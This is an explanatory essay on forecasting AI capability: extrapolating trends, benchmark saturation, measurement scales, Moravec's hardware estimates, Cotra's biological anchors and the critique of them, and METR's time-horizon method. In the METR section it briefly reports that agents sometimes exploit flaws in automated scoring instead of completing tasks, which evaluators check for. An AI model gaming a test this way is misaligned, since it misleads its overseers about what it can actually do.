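# Projecting AI progress to human-level and superhuman systems, and what "smart" means in such forecasts

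## What does it take to forecast how smart AI will become?

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when. The best-known forecasts give the year by which machines will match people across some broad range of work (human-level AI) or outperform the best people at it (superhuman AI). Officials, investors and the companies that build AI all plan around such dates. Many of these dates come from extrapolation, which extends a pattern in past data to dates or values that nobody has yet observed.

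To make a trend forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure of capability, a curve to fit to its past values, and a threshold at which they consider AI to be human-level or superhuman. Costa (2026) describes a similar method in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and adds that the resulting date is meaningful only if the target is well defined and the observations are comparable.

A chart in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI progress using a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability, here 80%. The paper selects ten OpenAI models, takes the logarithm of each one's time horizon, fits a straight line and extends it to the end of 2030, five years past the last data point. *Are AI Capabilities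 Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also starts from METR's measurements but fits an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, and so predicts a plateau in the near future. The S-curve fits the existing points more closely, but it also has more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier to get.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Most measures of capability start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, states that the model GPT-3 answered about 44% of MMLU questions correctly in 2020 and that several models scored above 86% by 2024. Human experts score roughly 90%.

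A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and a graph of their scores can then barely rise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index measures how close the top five models' scores are, relative to the expected noise. It can therefore also flag a test on which all the leading models are stuck at a low score, which they call stagnation, and some of the 29 may be stagnant in this sense.

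A plateau in scores on an old test is poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. The usual remedy is a harder test, but harder tests eventually stop being useful too. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among staff of a research group that tracks AI progress, the host estimates that most benchmarks stay useful for months and very good ones for a year or two. Replacements are also getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

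Paying people to sit the test provides the human score that a human-level threshold needs, but that score depends on who takes the test. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 questions from a very hard mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, did better than the average team but worse than all the teams' answers combined. Whether it had reached human level on those questions depends on which of those two scores is used as the threshold. A test can remain useful after models pass the human score because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, those models can still differ measurably from one another.

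### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

Forecasters often describe growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, or one every six months, while sixfold growth is one doubling every four and a half months or slightly more.

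A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially. On an ordinary graph, its early values sit near zero and its latest ones climb steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. This makes the trend easy to see and extend, but it also makes errors look small, since a point slightly off the line may be wrong by a factor of two or three.

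The arithmetic of the date is short. If the measure now stands at M, the threshold at T, and the doubling time is D, then

wait = D × log₂(T / M)

which is the number of doublings still to go, times the length of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems can complete five-hour tasks and that this length doubles every seven months. A threshold of 40 hours, a working week, is eight times higher: three doublings, or 21 months. A threshold of 160 hours, about a working month, takes five doublings, or 35 months. Quadrupling the bar has added only 14 months. With a doubling time of four months instead of seven, the two waits shrink to 12 and 20 months, and if the curve bends over before 40 hours there is no date at all.

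People who agree on the measure and on exponential growth can disagree widely about the threshold and still forecast similar dates. The problem is greater when they disagree about the curve or set their thresholds on different measures.

### What kind of number is a score?

Drawing a straight line through a set of scores also assumes that certain relations among the numbers correspond to something real. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which relations do, and three of its types matter here.

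An ordinal scale shows only order. Race placings, for example, show that one runner beat another, but they don't show whether the margin was a tenth of a second or a minute. An interval scale also shows the size of differences. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the gap between 20 and 30. But Celsius has an arbitrary zero, so ratios between Celsius temperatures are meaningless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes, an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has a true zero, so it also shows how many times greater one value is than another. The same two objects measure about 333 and 303 kelvin, so the hotter one is about 10% hotter.

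Stevens placed intelligence tests low in his hierarchy of measurement scales, writing that intelligence "is usefully assessed on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". He also held that only ratio scales properly permit taking logarithms, which calculating doubling times requires. Working time is on a ratio scale, since two hours is twice one hour, but that doesn't show that a system that can do two-hour tasks is twice as able as one limited to one-hour tasks. Percentages have a similar problem. Ninety correct answers are twice forty-five, but if the remaining questions are much harder, going from 85% to 95% may take a larger gain in ability than going from 40% to 50%.

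Costa's figures for six models that took both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, illustrate how much the choice of scale can affect a comparison of the same models. In percentage points, the gaps between models were about 30% wider on MMLU-Pro. In logarithms of the scores, they were about twice as wide. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), they were nearly the same on both tests. The figures themselves deserve little weight, because six models are very few and the two tests differ in content.

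Not all statisticians accept Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that using the scheme to choose statistical methods ignores decades of work in data analysis. Stevens conceded that researchers often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores, which his rules forbid. His types are best used to check wording. Saying "this model ranks higher" requires less of a scale than saying "progress was faster this year than last", and saying "twice as smart" requires the most.

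### Computing power, test scores and effects in the world

Forecasters extrapolate three kinds of quantity, each from a different stage of an AI system's development and use. Inputs such as computing power, data and money go into building the system. Test results record what it does under set conditions. Real-world effects appear once people and institutions use it.

Inputs are the easiest to count, but a forecaster who starts from them must still work out how much capability a given amount produces. Little public data connects the two. Costa compiled a set of 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a public estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, because the companies behind the leading closed models mostly do not disclose their training computation.

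AI's real-world effects are closer to what most people care about, but more factors influence them. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Better models could explain that rise, but so could a change in what mathematicians feel they ought to acknowledge. Effects may also lag far behind abilities. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They add that software spreads much faster, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months.

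A researcher who expects human-level systems by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

### Trends, surveys and models of causes

Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the past trend will keep driving it at a similar rate, and it does not require knowing what that was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score, the approach behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It projects that score to October 2028 and lists this assumption as a weakness. The drivers might slow down, or AI systems might start to speed up AI research, which would make the projection too low.

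Expert surveys use people's judgement instead of a curve. They can take in considerations that no dataset covers, but relying on them means assuming that knowing how to build AI helps in predicting it, and that those who reply resemble those who do not. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes two of the largest, from 2016 and 2022. Both defined experts as people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% of those approached replied in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the next one, a year later. That may be a sensible response to a year of fast progress, but it is a large change in an estimate that planners might have treated as settled.

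Forecasters use causal models to try to represent the process that drives AI progress. They might estimate how much computation human-level performance requires, then when developers will be able to afford it. This makes their assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them, but a model is only as reliable as its least certain quantity. Estimates of the human brain's computing power, a common reference point in these models, differ by orders of magnitude. In an older review of published forecasts, Epoch AI found that causal models gave earlier dates than "outside-view" models, which are based on general patterns rather than the mechanism.

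The three methods overlap in practice. Causal models include extrapolated trends, and survey respondents have seen those trends too, so agreement among the methods is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Three meanings of "smart"

The right measure of how smart AI is depends on what "smart" means. In ordinary speech, a smart person may be someone who knows a lot and can solve hard problems, someone who picks up new things quickly, or someone who gets things done. These traits often go together in people, and it is easy to switch between them when talking about AI becoming "smarter."

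Benchmarks mostly test knowledge and problem solving. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in late 2023, saturated in about two years. A system can answer such questions without being able to do everything a scientist with a PhD does, as the Epoch AI discussion of benchmarks illustrates, though people often describe GPQA as a test of PhD-level science.

A high score doesn't show that a system learns efficiently, because it may have seen vastly more examples than any person could. One way to test for efficient learning would be to have a system play an unfamiliar game many times in a row and see whether it improves, as people do. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) describes the existing evidence on whether AI can do this as negative but "surprisingly patchy".

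Getting things done in the world requires pursuing a goal despite obstacles, over time, and usually among other people. The definitions of advanced AI that Sarma and colleagues collect differ in how much of this they require. Some require a system to perform most economically valuable work as well as people do. A stricter one also requires it to adapt to new situations and learn new skills as well as the best professionals. Another requires it to form and pursue complex goals without instructions on how to reach them. A system could meet one of these definitions years before it met another.

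Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. The survey that produced the 2047 date for machines better than people at every task also included a question about the full automation of labour, and the median answer to that was 2116, 69 years later. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job, and one would expect the two dates to be close.

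A forecast date is hard to interpret when people disagree about the measure or the threshold, but anyone can check a forecast on a narrow question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for named benchmarks with the scores models had reached by the end of the year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. To make "human-level AI by 2047" checkable in the same way, forecasters would first have to settle which tasks count and which people the machines have to match.

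## How did forecasters project human-level machines from computer hardware?

Twentieth-century forecasters had no test that could measure progress all the way from existing programs to human-level ones, but they had decades of data on the falling cost of computing and one working example of human-level intelligence, the brain. So they estimated how much computing the brain does, extrapolated the growth of hardware, and took the year in which machines would match the brain as the likely date of human-level AI. In the formula for the wait, T is the brain's computing power, M is the power of current machines, and D is the doubling time of hardware.

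### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. A retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

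The riskiest step is scaling up by size, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers will find equally efficient ways to imitate it. Moravec's total allows 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

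Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equal to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. If so, the near-even match supported the estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and a fraction ten times smaller or larger would have made the same match support an estimate ten times higher or lower.

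The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec doubted that anyone would dedicate such a machine to imitating one person, so he also required the hardware to cost only about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would get there around 2016 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2024 if it took 18 months, and in 2033 if it took two years. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s, with home computers reaching 100 million MIPS before 2030.

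Moravec also tried to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers' budgets shrank and their numbers grew, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. On his scale, that is less computing power than an insect has.

Moravec's 1998 forecast gave a later date than one he had made ten years before. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of such forecasts by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed, and human-level AI with them, by about 2010. The hardware arrived on time or early, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky dates the hardware to 2008, though the fastest machines of 1998 were already within a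 factor of ten of the projected speed, which suggests an earlier date.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain's computing power than Moravec did, but also arrived at the 2020s. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, or between seven and eight more doublings, so the similar date implies much faster improvement in hardware. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI itself in the late 2020s.

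Kurzweil extended the same curve to 2049, when $1,000 would buy ten billion times the computing power of a brain. At a talk around 2004, Yudkowsky asked him how the curve could stay the same once machines thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that the machines' research was what would keep the curve on track.

### The biological anchors report

Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates for human-level AI on the hardware needed to run a mind and left out the computing power needed to create one. Moravec did expect large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to train programs that would be copied into many robots, but he based his date only on the robot's hardware.

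Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network on examples, which takes far more computation than answering a single question. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) therefore estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

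Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a FLOP being a single arithmetic operation. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run at human speed, to allow for cruder design. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she gave it about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The computation for training is then

training FLOP = F × H × K·Pᵅ

F is the computation for each second of the model's experience. H, the effective horizon, is roughly the number of seconds of experience needed for each useful training example. It is short if the model can learn from every word it predicts, and long if feedback on a plan takes months. K·Pᵅ is the number of examples, which rises with the number of parameters, P. Multiplying an F of 10¹⁶ by an H of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples gives a training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP.

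Cotra called the required length of the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She used three ranges for it and added three other comparisons with biology, for a total of six "anchors".

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a child's brain on the way to adulthood | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ |
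| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, years per example | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since early neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they reflect Cotra's judgement as well as biology. For the lifetime anchor, 10¹⁵ FLOP a second over a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. That was about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that so little could be enough and raised the figure to 10²⁸. She assigned 90% of the probability to the six anchors combined and 10% to the possibility that all of them were too low.

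The rest of the model estimates when developers could afford that much computation, as prices fall, budgets rise, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. The default settings assume that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. They also assume that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of GDP. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

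Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the short-horizon anchor's compute requirement every three years, which brings it from 10³¹ down to about 3 × 10³⁰ by 2025. The remaining gap is a factor of about 8,000, or 13 doublings. Falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms together close about 1.2 doublings a year, so the gap closes around 2035. The long-horizon anchor requires seven orders of magnitude more compute, and spending would hit its ceiling before developers reached it.

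By combining all the anchors, the report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In 2022, Cotra moved her median date earlier, to 2040.

### How far a factor of ten moves the date

Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly. Cotra took her figures on synapses, the connections between neurons, from a 2020 report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The report estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each handling a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, a range of more than two orders of magnitude. The number of operations each signal represents is also uncertain. If it is between one and 100, the total is 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, a range of more than four orders of magnitude.

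The effect on the date depends on the growth rate. If computing power multiplies by g each year, one order of magnitude takes

years = log 10 / log g

With an 18-month doubling time, which fits Moravec's date, that is five years, so an uncertainty of four orders of magnitude moves the crossing by 20 years. At 3.6-fold growth a year, an order of magnitude takes 1.8 years and the same uncertainty is worth about seven years. At 10.7-fold growth it is worth only about four. (The last two rates are what Cotra expected for computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and what later data showed.)

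In Cotra's formula, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power affects the estimate of training computation roughly twice. Ten times the computing power in the brain implies a model that does ten times the computation per second and has ten times the parameters, and more parameters require more training examples. If examples rise in proportion to parameters, four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain become eight in the computation needed for training.

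### Can a brain date a machine?

Yudkowsky argued that even a careful estimate of this kind could not predict when human-level AI would arrive. He wrote his critique as a dialogue, with invented speeches for Moravec and Open Philanthropy. In his view, the date depends on available computing power, on how much researchers know about building minds, and on how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph available computing power, but they have no such graph for knowledge and do not know how much less hardware researchers would need if they knew more.

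Yudkowsky's simplest argument compares computation to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He held that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts they use seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either one computes. For instance, neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and compensate by working in parallel, whereas a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another in the same time.

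Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a task at a steady rate. If methods double in efficiency every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that reached that level in the 2010s. He thought this plainly false, because the neural networks of 2006 gained little from being made larger, so extra computing power would have been wasted on them.

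In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report, arguing that its main use is to set a loose upper limit on the date. He reasoned that if a brute-force method would work at a certain cost, somebody will probably have used that method or a cheaper one by the time developers can afford it. New techniques would bring the date forward, as Yudkowsky expected.

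Karnofsky replied to the 20-watt analogy that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. This is a fair answer to the analogy because it gives a reason to prefer computation to power, but it does not supply the missing graph of knowledge.

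For Cotra's dates to be an upper limit, the brute-force method must also work, and Yudkowsky suspected that it would not. He guessed that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Cotra also did not present her dates only as a limit. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, she weighs reasons they might be too late against reasons they might be too early and settles on "a rough central estimate", so readers who took 2052 as the central estimate were following the report.

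### How the method has done

As of late 2026, Cotra's median looks too late. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, it will be at the early edge of her distribution, which put the chance of arrival by then at about 10%.

Cotra's error was mostly in the growth rate of effective computing power, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. She expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. She was close on spending and hardware prices but assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, against roughly 200% in the later data.

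Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the 2012 model fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise for a transformative task that no system can yet do. She acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part of her forecasting model. Alexander notes that measured progress in algorithms can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, so even the newer figure should not be treated as fixed.

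Cotra put most of her work into estimating the computation needed for training. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, her combined distribution for it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Alexander found that the choice of anchors matters little, because the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The model also used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, so its distribution of dates was too narrow despite the wide spread in the training estimate.

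Later forecasters kept the framework. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. This result is encouraging for the method but weak evidence for the date, because Crox chose the inputs after five years of unexpectedly fast progress and nobody yet knows whether the threshold is right.

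Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did, and later events have led most forecasters to expect it sooner as well. But he expected it sooner because he thought a new approach would probably overtake the one she had modelled. So far developers have mostly enlarged and refined the same kind of neural network, and their models are now well beyond GPT-4. They have also changed the training considerably, so nobody has run his thought experiment with the exact GPT-3 design. From 2024 they made large gains by letting models compute for longer before answering, which a forecast of training computation does not capture. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the new approach Yudkowsky expected.

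Moravec argued that more hardware would help because it would let programs learn from data what programmers could not write by hand, which describes the AI of the 2020s well. Karnofsky calls Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive for its time if it is read as a range of 2010 to 2020, since most people then thought human-level AI was nowhere close. But no human-level system had appeared by 2020, and Yudkowsky points out that a wide enough range can contain the right answer by luck.

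### What "smart" meant in these forecasts

Moravec put animals and machines on a single scale of computing power, where a 100-MIPS robot ranked with a housefly. On this view, being smart is mainly a matter of computing capacity, most of which people use for things they do without thinking. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that most of our "intuitive smarts" is unconscious and that early AI researchers were wrong to copy only conscious reasoning.

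Moravec did not expect machines to match people at everything at once. He compared human abilities to a landscape under a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Forecasters can estimate the water level from computing power, but not the height of each peak. Deep Blue, with a thirtieth of the brain's estimated computing power, beat the best human chess player but could do nothing else.

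Cotra's threshold is closer to "smart" in the sense of getting things done, since a model counts as transformative because of its effects on the world. Her anchors also reflect a disagreement about which abilities would produce those effects. If skill at brief tasks is enough, or carries over to longer ones, the short-horizon anchor applies. If a model must be able to learn complex new skills over months or years, as people do, the long-horizon anchor is the better guide, and training takes about ten million times as much computation. At the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, an increase of that size would take about 13 years.

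## How are AI capability trends measured and extended today?

Cotra's anchors depended on the length of the tasks a transformative model would have to learn, which she could only guess in 2020. AI systems can now do enough useful work for researchers to test this directly. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) rates it by its scores on many benchmarks. Forecasters extrapolate both measures, much as Moravec extrapolated the growth of hardware. But both are statistical estimates, and their errors affect the forecast dates.

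### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They try to finish self-contained computer tasks as quickly as possible. The tasks take from a second to more than 20 hours.

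METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while an ordinary average would be two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. METR could not get valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure for those.

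METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run commands, see the results and try again. Each agent attempts each task six to eight times, and an automatic check marks each attempt pass or fail. Staff also review suspicious passes, because agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of completing the task.

Agents usually pass most of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones. METR fits a curve to this decline:

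P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit finds the best values of h and α for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope α determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

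In an invented example, h is two hours and α is 0.7. The agent then has an 81% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance for a two-hour task and a 19% chance for a 16-hour task. The 80% time horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/α), or about 17 minutes.

Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR reduces the weight of each task in a large family. A family of 20 similar tasks counts for about as much as four or five unrelated ones.

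The last step is to plot the base-2 logarithm of h against release date for models that led the field when they came out, and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR's fitted line for all the leading models since 2023 has a doubling time of 4.3 months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is not built into the estimates.

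### Human time and machine time

A 12-hour time horizon means that a model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours. People often misread it as the length of time the model can work alone. METR states that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. An agent might also run for days on easy work without raising its horizon, because METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

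The people METR hires for the comparison are also less capable than "skilled professional" may suggest, because they have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the code might finish the same job much sooner. A two-hour task, in METR's terms, is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task can therefore matter as much as its length when someone is deciding whether to delegate it.

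METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, so a time horizon measured on software tasks should not be treated as a general measure.

### Three versions of the chart

METR's original chart, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and showed the time horizon of leading models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. As models improved, the set began to run short of tasks hard enough to test them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

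The table gives the doubling time for each set of tasks and each trend-line start date. The version 1.1 figure for the trend since 2019 uses the original estimates for the three oldest models.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the set of tasks. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 roughly halves the doubling time, while switching to the new tasks shortens the more recent doubling times by about a fifth. On the new tasks, METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

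Models soon reached the limit of the enlarged set too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March 2026 that the set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

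METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where the work required judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information, a technology news site, as reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

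These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time of about 110 days is plausible, since it lies between version 1.1's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. Both news reports compare it with a four-month doubling time on the original chart, which makes the pace seem almost unchanged, but METR's own figure for that chart was seven months. Four months is close to version 1.1's trend since 2023.

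### How accurate are the horizons?

METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. The roughly 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so there are few at any given length, and a model that happens to be good at those few gets a much longer horizon.

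When METR removed the tasks that anyone can find online, about 15% of the set, the 50% time horizon moved by 5 to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems that involve optimising a program. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that kind of problem. Having seen the solutions in training could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

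Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. METR also tried other reasonable curves, and estimates of the model's 50% horizon varied among them by a factor of about 1.5.

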